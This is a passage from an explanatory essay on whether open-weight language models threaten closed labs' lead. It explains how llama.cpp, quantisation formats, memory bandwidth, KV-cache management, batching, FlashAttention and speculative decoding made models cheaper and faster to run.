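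Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. That counts against his bet on Google, but it doesn't support Sernau's case, because both rivals are closed labs.

SemiAnalysis had disagreed with the memo when it published it, and in August 2023 it argued much more bluntly that compute mattered. *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) divided AI developers into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor", after the graphics chips that train most models. The GPU-rich were a handful of firms that each owned more than 20,000 of Nvidia's leading chips. The GPU-poor included most open-source researchers and well-known companies such as Hugging Face. Patel and Nishball thought that many of the GPU-poor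 were wasting their time by fine-tuning models on chips with too little memory and competing on leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. Google, meanwhile, was on course to use five times GPT-4's training compute by the end of the year.

They had a strong case against the idea that hobbyists would train the next leading model. But their article is harder to use in defence of closed labs, because they expected Meta to have the second-largest stock of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta was giving its models away. Even if compute decides who can train the best model, the owner can still release the weights, and a rich company can weaken its competitors by releasing a good model for free.

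### A lead that earns less

A lab can stay ahead and still find it hard to charge more for its models. Companies use language models to summarise documents, extract data, write routine code and answer customers' questions, and much of this work doesn't need the best model. Once a cheaper open-weight model does a task well enough, the buyer has little reason to pay more. This is the practical ceiling from Pilz and colleagues' model, applied to one task at a time. As open models improve, they become good enough for more tasks, and a closed lab can charge extra only for tasks that are still too hard for open models. To keep its income, the lab has to keep finding new tasks that people will pay for.

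By July 2026 some investors and software executives held this view, and several spoke to Axios for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. One investor expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries and thought the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared using a leading model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Krikorian is not neutral, as Mozilla has promoted open-source software for decades. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were too expensive.

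Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis also took the worry seriously. They wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models might become a commodity if open ones stayed capable enough at a fraction of the cost, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. They described a cycle in which a closed lab finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. On this account, the closed lab keeps regaining its lead but has only a limited time to make money from each advance. They nevertheless thought their findings were less bad for closed labs than readers might first assume. They still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 could score higher on their own tests. They attributed this partly to the products Anthropic had built around its model and partly to the limits of the tests.

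Even if the investor is right about queries, the labs wouldn't necessarily lose 95% of the money. If, for illustration, a hard query brought in twenty times as much as a routine one, the remaining 5% of queries would account for about half of all spending. How much the labs would lose depends on how much of the valuable work is also hard.

It is also unclear whether a lead that earns less could last. Fogelson and colleagues note that leading labs can keep multiplying their compute only if their revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. If it doesn't, the gap in spending narrows, which shortens the lag in the earlier example. Closed labs could then lose their lead for lack of money, even if volunteers never out-invented them. Google is less exposed to this than OpenAI or Anthropic because it can pay for training with advertising revenue.

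### Where the three views disagree

The table lists what to expect under each view. A short lag alone would not show which view is right, because faster shared progress can shorten the lag without changing who is ahead.

| Question | The lead ends | Compute preserves the lead | The lead lasts but earns less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the models faster and cheaper to run? | Mostly volunteers, at a pace the labs couldn't match | Mostly well-funded labs and professional researchers | Anyone, as long as the methods are public |
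| Were the cheap models of 2023 as good as claimed? | Yes, or very nearly | No, they mostly imitated the style of better models | Good enough for routine work |
| Does the lag shrink? | Yes, until open models overtake closed ones | Perhaps, but it does not disappear | It becomes short enough that many buyers can wait |
| What do followers depend on? | Public research and one another's work | Large budgets, chips, and the closed labs' own outputs and discoveries | A steady supply of good open-weight models |
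| Do prices follow? | Yes, even for the best models | Not for the best models | Yes, for every task that an open model can do |

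## How volunteers made LLaMA run on laptops and phones

Meta's code for LLaMA needed an Nvidia graphics chip and several large software packages. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, wrote a small replacement, llama.cpp, that ran on an ordinary processor and needed no other software. He had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. In the notes to the first version of llama.cpp, he wrote that it "was hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea if it worked correctly.

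He listed many gaps in the program. It could run only LLaMA-7B, because he hadn't worked out how to combine the larger models' files. The compressed version worked only on Apple's chips. He suspected mistakes in the code that splits text into tokens, and he didn't know how much the compression harmed the output. In the sample run he published, the model gave ten sensible steps for building a website, then began repeating itself about what a website is. But it wrote about 16 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

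The Raspberry Pi and Pixel 6 versions that followed within three days were much slower. Artem Andreenko ran LLaMA-7B on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory and reported about ten seconds per token in a message that Willison (2023) reposted. The blog post *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* (2023) reported that by the end of March an older phone, the Pixel 5, generated one token per second. Edwards (2023) tried the 7B model on a MacBook Air for the Ars Technica article *You can now run a GPT-3-level AI model on your laptop*. He found it very impressive for such a machine but not as good as ChatGPT, and warned that installing it still took some technical skill.

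### Memory sets the speed

A processor does arithmetic on numbers held in a small memory on the chip itself. An A100 has only 40 MB of this memory, so it has to fetch a language model's weights from main memory a little at a time. It needs all of them for every token. It also can't start on the next token until it has finished the current one, because each token depends on those before it. The rate at which a computer can fetch data from main memory is called its memory bandwidth, and it limits how fast a single user can get text:

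tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

A MacBook with Apple's basic M2 chip can read 100 GB a second from memory. LLaMA-7B takes up 13 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the laptop has to read all the weights for each token, so it can produce at most about 8 tokens a second, however quickly it does the arithmetic. Compressing the weights to 3.5 GB raises that limit to about 29, so the compression that lets a model fit in a laptop's memory also makes it faster.

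Real speeds are lower than these ceilings. *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* reports about 16 tokens a second for the compressed 7B model on an M2 MacBook Pro. That is a little over half the ceiling if the machine had the basic chip, and a smaller fraction if it had an M2 Pro or M2 Max, which have two and four times the bandwidth. The post also calculates ceilings from bandwidth, but its formula counts the weights twice, so its ceilings are half what they should be. For an M1 MacBook Air, which can fetch 68 GB a second, it gives 10 tokens a second instead of nearly 20.

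For a single user, speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can fetch the model's weights from memory, not by arithmetic. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the chip does one operation for every byte it fetches. An A100 can do about 161 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. A company can use that capacity by serving many users at once, but someone running one conversation on a laptop can't.

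Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this point in an August 2023 post that Willison (2023) quoted. He described the chip as "sucking model weights through a straw". By his figures, an A100 has about 200 times the computing power of an M2 but only about 20 times the bandwidth, so the M2 should be about 20 times slower. The 200 figure uses the A100's speed on 4-bit whole numbers, and with 16-bit numbers the ratio is about 45. His conclusion still holds because it depends only on the bandwidth.

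Andreenko got about 0.1 tokens a second on the Raspberry Pi, although its bandwidth of roughly 4 GB a second should allow about one. This was probably because the model didn't fit in memory. Gerganov's first version needed about 4.5 GB and the Pi had 4 GB, so it probably had to fetch part of the model from its much slower storage card for every token. *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* suggests instead that the processor couldn't keep up with the arithmetic, which seems less likely.

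### Storing a weight in four bits

Gerganov's quantisation cut each weight from 16 bits, which can represent more than 60,000 values, to four bits, which can represent only 16. If the whole model shared the same 16 values, most weights would end up far from their original values. Gerganov's format, Q4_0, avoids this by grouping the weights into blocks of 32 and giving each block its own scale (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). The program divides each weight by its block's scale, rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7, and stores that number. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by the scale.

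For example, suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.160. A scale of 0.02 makes that weight exactly −8 steps. The table shows what happens to it and three other weights in the block.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.160 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.160 | 0 |
| 0.073 | 3.65 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.040 | 0.009 |
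| 0.004 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If this block also contained a weight of −0.8, the scale would have to be 0.1, and the last three weights in the table would come back as 0.1, 0 and 0. Keeping blocks to 32 weights limits this error to the other 31, but smaller blocks take more space overall because each one needs its own scale. According to the documentation of oxillama-quant, a later program that reads the same format, each block uses 16 bytes for the 32 stored numbers and 2 bytes for the scale. That is 144 bits for 32 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

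*llama.cpp の Q4_0 とか Q4_1 って何?*, by uint256_t, records that the earliest files were slightly larger because they used 32-bit scales. The larger scales brought the total to 5 bits per weight, which accounts for the 4.2 GB file on Willison's laptop.

Gerganov and the other contributors measure the harm from quantisation by perplexity. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. The contributors normally calculate perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and they warn in llama.cpp's documentation that their figures aren't comparable with those of other projects. The next table comes from llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation. F16 is the original 16-bit model, and the first digit in every other name is the nominal number of bits. Formats ending in 1 store a minimum value for each block as well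 as a scale, which helps when a block's weights aren't centred on zero. A thread is a part of the program that runs in parallel with others, usually on its own processor core.

| Model and format | Bits per weight | File size | Perplexity | Milliseconds per token, 4 threads | Milliseconds per token, 8 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, F16 | 16.0 | 13.0 GB | 5.9066 | 127 | 122 |
| 7B, Q8_0 | 8.5 | 6.7 GB | 5.9070 | 72 | 67 |
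| 7B, Q5_1 | 6.0 | 4.7 GB | 5.9481 | 83 | 56 |
| 7B, Q5_0 | 5.5 | 4.3 GB | 5.9862 | 76 | 52 |
| 7B, Q4_1 | 5.0 | 3.9 GB | 6.0912 | 54 | 45 |
| 7B, Q4_0 | 4.5 | 3.5 GB | 6.1565 | 55 | 43 |
| 13B, F16 | 16.0 | 25.0 GB | 5.2543 | – | – |
| 13B, Q8_0 | 8.5 | 13 GB | 5.2548 | 131 | 128 |
| 13B, Q5_1 | 6.0 | 9.1 GB | 5.2706 | 160 | 105 |
| 13B, Q5_0 | 5.5 | 8.3 GB | 5.2856 | 148 | 98 |
| 13B, Q4_1 | 5.0 | 7.6 GB | 5.3608 | 105 | 82 |
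| 13B, Q4_0 | 4.5 | 6.8 GB | 5.3860 | 103 | 73 |

(The developers now mark these figures as outdated. They also seem to count a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes. In ordinary gigabytes the smallest file is 3.8 GB, which lowers the MacBook's ceiling from 29 tokens a second to about 26.)

Storing each weight in 8 bits barely reduced quality. Using 4 bits raised the 7B model's perplexity by about 4% and the 13B model's by 2.5%. At 4 bits, LLaMA-13B took up about half as much space as LLaMA-7B did at 16 bits, but still predicted text much better, with a perplexity of 5.39 against 5.91. It was also faster, at 73 milliseconds per token against 122. Someone with limited memory was therefore better off running the larger model at 4 bits than the smaller one at 16.

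The timings mostly fit the bandwidth argument. The documentation doesn't name the test machine, but at 16 bits the machine read about 110 GB of weights a second, and doubling the number of threads hardly helped, as one would expect if memory bandwidth was the limit. The 4-bit file is 3.6 times smaller, but the model ran only 2.8 times faster. Unpacking the compressed weights takes some work. With only four threads, that work could outweigh the benefit of reading less data, and the 5-bit formats ran more slowly than the larger 8-bit one.

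### Correcting for rounding errors

Q4_0 rounds each weight without regard to the others. Researchers in Austria and Switzerland had already published a more careful method before LLaMA came out. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, reasoned that errors in individual weights matter only if they change what a layer of the network produces. If **W** is a layer's matrix of weights and **X** is a sample of the inputs that reach the layer, the method looks for a quantised matrix **Ŵ** that makes

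‖**WX** − **ŴX**‖²

as small as possible. This is the total squared difference between the layer's original outputs and its new ones. For the sample, Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from random web pages.

GPTQ rounds the weights in a row one at a time. After each one, it adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to cancel as much of the error as it can. In a made-up example, a layer has two weights, both 0.14, its two inputs are always equal, and it can store only multiples of 0.1. When both inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.28. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple gives 0.1 and 0.1, for an output of 0.2. GPTQ would round the first weight to 0.1 and add the missing 0.04 to the second, making it 0.18, which rounds to 0.2. The output is then 0.3, so the error is 0.02 instead of 0.08, even though the second weight ends up further from its original value.

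With real inputs, the size of each adjustment depends on how the inputs vary together. If rounding weight *i* leaves an error *e* (the original value minus the rounded one), GPTQ changes each remaining weight *j* by

δⱼ = −*e* × [**H**⁻¹]ⱼᵢ ÷ [**H**⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where **H** = 2**XX**ᵀ.

Two inputs that tend to rise and fall together can compensate for each other well, so the adjustment between their weights is large. The formula comes from an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which took about an hour to quantise an image model with 25 million weights. That method chose the best rounding order for each row of the matrix, so it had to update **H**⁻¹ separately for each row. Frantar and colleagues found that the order made little difference in large layers. Using the same order for every row let them share the updates among all the rows, which cuts the work by a factor of about 4,000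 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

Quantising OPT-175B, the largest of Meta's OPT models, with GPTQ took about four hours on one A100. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised the model's perplexity only from 8.34 to 8.37, whereas plain rounding raised it to 10.54, worse than the uncompressed 13-billion-parameter version of OPT. At 3 bits, perplexity was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with plain rounding, which means the plainly rounded model no longer worked.

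At 3 bits, OPT-175B took up 63 GB and ran on a single A100 instead of five. It was also 3.25 times faster, and 4.5 times faster on a cheaper chip with less bandwidth. Frantar and colleagues stressed that the speedup came entirely from moving less data, because the chip did as much arithmetic as before.

Quantisation generally hurt small models more. The perplexity of OPT-6.7B, which is about the size of the LLaMA model that people ran on their phones, rose from 10.86 to 11.39 at 4 bits and to 14.86 at 3 bits. The results for the 175-billion-parameter model are therefore a poor guide to what a phone owner could expect.

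Gerganov's version of plain rounding worked on LLaMA, even though plain rounding did so badly on OPT, probably in part because he used small blocks. The plain rounding in the OPT tests used one scale for an entire row, which can be thousands of weights long, so a single large weight could harm far more weights than the 31 others in one of Gerganov's blocks. GPTQ also benefited from smaller groups. Using a separate scale for every 128 weights lowered the perplexity of OPT-175B at 3 bits from 8.68 to 8.45 and added only about 0.15 bits per weight.

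### K-quants

Smaller blocks and extra minimum values improve accuracy but take up space, which matters more when each weight has fewer bits. A 2-bit format with blocks of 16 weights, and a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum for each block, would use as many bits on the scales and minimums as on the weights. On 29 April 2023, Iwan Kawrakow proposed quantising the scales as well (ikawrakow 2023, *QX_4 quantization*). The blocks would form "super-blocks", each with one precise scale, and every block inside would need only a short, rough one.

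He and other contributors developed this idea into formats known as k-quants. In the 4-bit version, Q4_K, a super-block holds 256 weights in eight blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and the super-block has two 16-bit numbers for converting these back to full values, according to the llama.cpp source code. The weights take 1,024 bits, the block scales and minimums take 96, and the two 16-bit numbers take 32. The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_K therefore stores a minimum for every block, as Q4_1 does, in the same space as Q4_0.

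K-quants also let the developers use more bits for the parts of the model where errors do the most harm. The models are therefore larger than their names suggest. On Llama 2 7B, the popular Q4_K_M mixture averages 4.84 bits per weight, and Q2_K, nominally 2-bit, averages 3.35. At higher precision, almost no quality is lost. In Sagrista's *GGUF quantization guide*, the 6-bit version of a 7B model adds 0.004 to its perplexity, compared with 0.25 for Q4_0, but its file is about 50% larger than the Q4_0 file.

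The llama.cpp update *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, which introduced these formats, reports speeds that closely fit the bandwidth argument. On an ordinary processor, the 5-bit model was 22% larger than the 4-bit one and ran about 20% slower, and the 6-bit model was 44% larger and ran about 40% slower. On the type of processor Apple uses, however, the 3-bit format was 22% slower than the 4-bit one despite being smaller, presumably because it took more work to unpack.

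The same notes describe a bug in the code for running 2-bit models on Nvidia chips. The 7B model's answers to a few prompts still looked reasonable, and the programmer noticed the problem only when larger models produced nonsense. A quick look at the output can therefore be misleading, yet many early verdicts on quantised LLaMA relied on this sort of casual testing.

Kurt tested these formats more systematically on Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model. The smallest 3-bit version was 77% smaller than the original and got 68.3% of grade-school maths problems right, compared with 77.6% for the original. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 63.5% to 59.3%, and its score on a common-sense test fell by less than a point. A larger 3-bit mixture, still 73% smaller than the original, got 74.1% of the maths problems right. Compression probably harms maths more because the problems take several steps, so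 a model can seem unharmed in conversation but be noticeably worse at harder work.

### What "100x faster" meant

On 5 April 2023, the programmer Justine Tunney (2023) announced that llama.cpp could now "load LLaMA 100x faster using half as much memory". The change shortened the time between starting the program and having the weights ready, but it didn't make text generation any faster.

The old version read the file from disk and copied the weights into its own memory. The operating system also kept a copy of the file in case a program needed it again, so there could be two copies of the model in memory. The new version used a standard function, mmap, which makes a file on disk appear to a program as if it were already in memory. The program can then use the operating system's copy directly instead of making a second one. If the file is still in memory from an earlier run, the program can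 start almost at once. The first run after the computer restarts still has to read the weights from disk.

A contributor called apaz-cli first put mmap underneath the existing loading code, which cut loading time by only 18% because the code still copied everything. Tunney then wrote a rough demonstration that saved the program's entire memory to a file and mapped it back in, to prove that loading could be practically instant. Slaren, whom Tunney described as an anonymous person from 4chan, noticed that LLaMA-7B came in a single file with its weights already in the right order, and got mmap working for that model without changing the file format.

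Meta had split each matrix of weights in the larger models across several files, some matrices by rows and others by columns. LLaMA-65B came in eight files. A program can't map a matrix whose pieces are in separate files, so Tunney designed a new format that put the pieces back together and wrote a tool to convert people's existing copies. Another contributor, oKatanaaa, worked out how to map the models on Windows, which lacks mmap but has similar functions.

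In Gerganov's first sample run, loading took 1.3 seconds out of 34, so instant loading would have shortened the run by only 4%. Faster loading helped far more with large models and for people who restarted the program often. Tunney pointed out that users still had to wait for the model to process their prompt before it wrote anything.

Halving the memory made larger models practical. Tunney wrote that a PC with 32 GB could now comfortably run the 30B model, whose 4-bit file is 20 GB, and that one user had LLaMA-13B running on an old Android phone. But the model still had to fit in memory to run quickly. The computer needs every weight for every token, so if only half of a 20 GB model fits in memory, it has to read at least 10 GB from disk for each token. At 2 GB a second, a fast rate for a disk, the reading alone takes five seconds.

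### Running models at home in 2026

llama.cpp is no longer just a volunteer project. In February 2026 ggml.ai, the company Gerganov had set up around it, joined Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, the two planned to make new models work with llama.cpp more easily and to make the software simpler for ordinary users. There was plenty to fix. In March Gerganov wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that a request to a local model passes through a long chain of programs by different developers, and that what users see is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". Some of the disappointment with local models may therefore come from the software around them.

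The best open-weight models have become too large for home computers. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights, most of them in small sub-networks called experts. It uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for any one token, so it reads 104 billion weights per token, but the computer still has to hold all 2.8 trillion. Moonshot trained the model to work with mostly 4-bit weights and released it in that form, so volunteers had to start from a model that was already compressed.

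In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the Hugging Face user qtum shrank Kimi K3 to an average of between one and two bits per weight and compared several versions on the same machine. Sizes are in GiB (1,024³ bytes).

| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full quality, mostly 4-bit | 1,454 GiB | 1.35 | – |
| Compressed by Unsloth, a company | 553 GiB | 1.88 | 40% |
| Compressed by qtum | 540 GiB | 1.92 | 43% |
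| Compressed by qtum, with 64 of the 896 experts in each layer removed | 503 GiB | 1.96 | 46% |

For comparison, 4-bit quantisation had raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity by only 4%. qtum found that the smaller versions still did well in spot checks of reasoning and code, and that removing the experts made no statistically significant difference. But the test covered only twelve passages of 512 tokens, too few to detect a small loss. The uncompressed model's perplexity of 1.35 means it was almost certain of nearly every token, so these Wikipedia articles were probably in its training data, and part of the increase may only reflect the loss of memorised text.

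The weights can't be compressed much further. When qtum tried a format that keeps little more than the sign of each weight, the perplexity rose to about 500,000. Even the smallest usable version needs about 515 GB of memory. qtum ran the 540 GiB version on a server with eight H100 chips and two terabytes of memory, where it generated 6.8 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Gerganov's first run of LLaMA-7B.

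A good laptop can run a much smaller model quite well. In April 2026, Willison (2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*) tried a 27-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which quantisation had reduced from 55.6 GB to 16.8 GB. He reported on Hacker News that it wrote about 26 tokens a second on a new MacBook Pro and used around 20 GB of memory. In June, Willison (2026) noted that Gerganov used the same model almost daily for coding, though only for small tasks and "nothing really impressive".

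Its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, came out in August. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that the 17 GB version could find the pelicans in a photograph, build a working web page from a single request, and work as a coding agent. He thought it would have been competitive with the best closed models a year earlier, though this is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement. In November Willison (2026) got it to interpret the raw weights of a small model, repeating an example from a paper that had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

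Very little of this progress came from better compression. A 17 GB file for 27 billion weights uses 5 bits per weight, the same as Gerganov's first version of LLaMA-7B. K-quants use those bits better, but the progress came mainly from Alibaba training a far better model. Volunteers had already made the large one-off reduction, from 16 bits to about 5, in March 2023.

Speed is still the main drawback. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second on an expensive laptop with 128 GB of memory. A MacBook that reads only 100 GB a second from memory could generate at most about 6 tokens a second with the same file. OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol generated 74 tokens a second, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna generated 184. Newer models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer, so each task takes many more tokens. On its default setting, Qwen 3.8 27B took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle,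 and spent most of that time on 22,276 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it took just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. A programmer writing for Pedal Assist Coding got good results from the model on a Mac Studio desktop, but found that some work took 15 to 20 times as long as it would have taken Claude Sonnet.

Qwen 3.8 has a small extra component that guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. When the guesses are right, the computer fetches the weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. This made the model about 72% faster on Willison's other machine, a small Nvidia desktop computer.

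## Who invented the faster methods, and whether closed labs were slower

llama.cpp serves one person on one laptop. OpenAI has thousands of people waiting for answers at any moment, so it cares less about fitting a model into a small memory than about how much text each chip can produce in an hour. If volunteers were setting a pace that closed labs couldn't match, the methods that help with this should have come from volunteers, or at least reached the labs late. Most of them came from universities and from Google, and several were in print before LLaMA leaked.

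### Sharing each weight among many users

Serving many people at once lets a company use the arithmetic capacity that a single user leaves idle. If 50 people are waiting, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all 50, which engineers call batching. Generating 50 tokens, one for each person, then takes only a little longer than generating one. Even with one user, the chip can reuse each weight across the tokens in a prompt, because it has the whole prompt from the start.

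Memory limits how far a company can take this. To generate each token, a transformer compares the current position with every earlier token in the conversation, a step called attention. Each earlier token has two lists of numbers in every layer. The key determines how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information it contributes. Programs keep these lists in memory, in the key-value cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. All users share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

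Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated the size of this cache for OPT-13B. LLaMA-13B has the same width and number of layers, so the sum is the same:

2 lists × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes per token

A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the most LLaMA could handle, needs 1.7 GB of cache. On an A100 with 40 GB of memory, the weights take up 26 GB, and Kwon and colleagues estimate that about 12 GB is left for the cache. That is enough for about 15,700 tokens, or seven full-length conversations.

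Serving even seven conversations at once raises this A100's total output fivefold. The chip reads about 1,500 GB a second, so with one full-length conversation it needs at least 18 milliseconds to fetch the weights and the cache, and can write at most 54 tokens a second. With seven, it has to fetch about 38 GB for each step, which takes 25 milliseconds. Each user then gets 40 tokens a second, a quarter fewer, but the chip produces 278 in total. It would need at least 200 conversations to keep its arithmetic units busy, far more than its memory can hold.

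Google had met this problem on a larger scale. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) estimated that a model with more than 500 billion weights would need 3 TB of cache for 512 conversations of 2,048 tokens, three times the size of the weights. Attention normally runs many comparisons, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own keys and values. Google's PaLM used a variant called multiquery attention, in which all the heads share one set. Combined with a better way of dividing the cache among 64 chips, this raised the longest context PaLM could handle in a batch of 512 from 330 tokens to 10,700.

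LLaMA did not have this feature. Later Llama models use a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a set of keys and values. Han and Qu (2026) point out in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* that this makes the cache of Llama 3.1 8B a quarter of the size that estimates based on older models would suggest. In this respect, the open models were catching up with Google, which had already built the sharing of keys and values into PaLM.

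### Packing more conversations onto a chip

Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. A simple server collects a batch of requests, runs it until the longest answer is complete, and only then starts another. Suppose four answers run to 10, 20, 30 and 100 tokens. The server keeps four places occupied for 100 steps, enough to generate 400 tokens, but produces only 160 useful ones.

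Orca, a system that researchers at Seoul National University and the company FriendliAI described in 2022, avoids this by rearranging the batch after every token, so the next request takes an answer's place as soon as it ends. This technique is now called continuous batching. FriendliAI didn't release Orca, so Kwon and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their own version to test against.

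They found that existing systems still wasted most of the memory they set aside for the cache. The length of an answer can't be known in advance, so a server reserved one unbroken stretch of memory big enough for the longest possible answer. In their tests, only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held anything the model was using.

Their solution, PagedAttention, borrows an idea from operating systems. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and keeps a list of where each conversation's blocks are, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. The server adds a block only when a conversation needs one, so each conversation wastes at most 15 places, all in its last block. Conversations that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, can also share blocks.

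Kwon and colleagues built a serving program called vLLM around this method and released its code. On requests modelled on real ChatGPT conversations, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests per second as a version of Orca that always reserved the maximum memory, with similar delays. It handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as an idealised Orca that was given the length of every answer in advance. On a translation task with LLaMA-13B, where every prompt began with the same five examples, it handled 3.6 times as many as the idealised version.

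The gain was smallest for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model on short requests, where the server had plenty of memory for the cache and arithmetic became the limit. Paging also slows the attention code, which has to look up the location of each block. In the original tests, this code ran 20% to 26% slower than Nvidia's. In *vAttention*, Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) later found that vLLM's paged code was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, the leading attention program of the time. They argued that a server could manage memory flexibly without making programmers rewrite their attention code for paging. But attention is only part of the work, so a server with slower attention can still have much higher throughput overall if it fits several times as many conversations in memory.

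### Attention with less traffic to memory

Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford developed FlashAttention in 2022 to address a different source of delay. When a model reads a text of *N* tokens, each head compares every token with every other, producing a table of *N* × *N* scores, or about a million scores per head for 1,024 tokens. Ordinary programs wrote this table to the chip's main memory, read it back to convert the scores into weightings that add up to one, then read it again to combine the values.

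In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) processed the table one small block at a time in the much faster memory on the chip and never stored the whole table. Each score has to be divided by a total to become a weighting, and the full total is not known until the last block. They therefore kept a running total and the largest score so far, and rescaled the earlier results whenever a new block changed either one. The method gives the same answer as ordinary attention and needs memory in proportion to *N* instead of *N*².

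In one test on GPT-2, FlashAttention cut traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the chip did 13% more arithmetic. Dao and colleagues measured speedups of up to 7.6 times for attention alone and about 3 times for training GPT-2 on texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention helps mainly with training and reading long prompts. A model writing one token at a time calculates only one row of the table, so there is no large table to avoid storing.

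### Letting a small model guess

The component in Qwen 3.8 that predicts several tokens ahead relies on speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias developed at Google and described in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). A small, fast model generates the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass, which takes hardly any longer than producing one token. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own.

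The program accepts and rejects guesses in a way that guarantees the text is statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone. If the small model gives its guess a probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the program accepts the guess with probability *p* ÷ *q*, or always if *p* is larger. For example, if the only possible next words are "cat" and "dog", the small model might give "cat" a probability of 0.8 and the large model 0.5. The program then accepts "cat" five times in eight, so "cat" appears with probability 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. Whenever it rejects "cat", it writes "dog", which raises the probability of "dog" from 0.2 to 0.5.

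If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the small model makes *k* guesses at a time, each pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and five guesses, that is 3.7 tokens per pass, for about 1.6 times as much arithmetic, since the work on rejected guesses is wasted. In practice, Leviathan and colleagues made T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, two to three times faster.

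DeepMind, then separate from Google's own research division, developed the same idea independently. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (February 2023), Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with a 4-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla's average time per token fell from 14.1 milliseconds to 7.5 when summarising news articles and to 5.7 when writing code, which has more predictable stretches. For code, this was faster than the chips' memory bandwidth would have allowed with one token per pass.

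Neither group was the first to use the name. *Speculative Decoding*, whose first version dates from March 2022, used a specially designed model to guess many tokens at once. In its own comparison on translation, the speedup was almost 5 times, against less than 3 for Google's method. But the guessing model had to be purpose-built, while Google could use small models it already had.

All of these gains depend on spare arithmetic capacity, which a busy server uses up through batching. *EMS-SD* (2024) reports that the speedup from ordinary speculative decoding falls quickly as the batch grows. The method therefore suits a person at home, or a company willing to pay for very fast answers, better than a company trying to serve as many people as possible per chip. With long conversations, though, fetching the caches can slow even a large batch, which leaves some arithmetic capacity free for checking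 guesses.

### Longer contexts from Reddit

Volunteers made their most original contribution to the problem of handling longer texts. LLaMA could handle only 2,048 tokens, about three pages of small print in a book, and its predictions became very poor beyond that. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured a perplexity of 7.2 for LLaMA-7B at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096.

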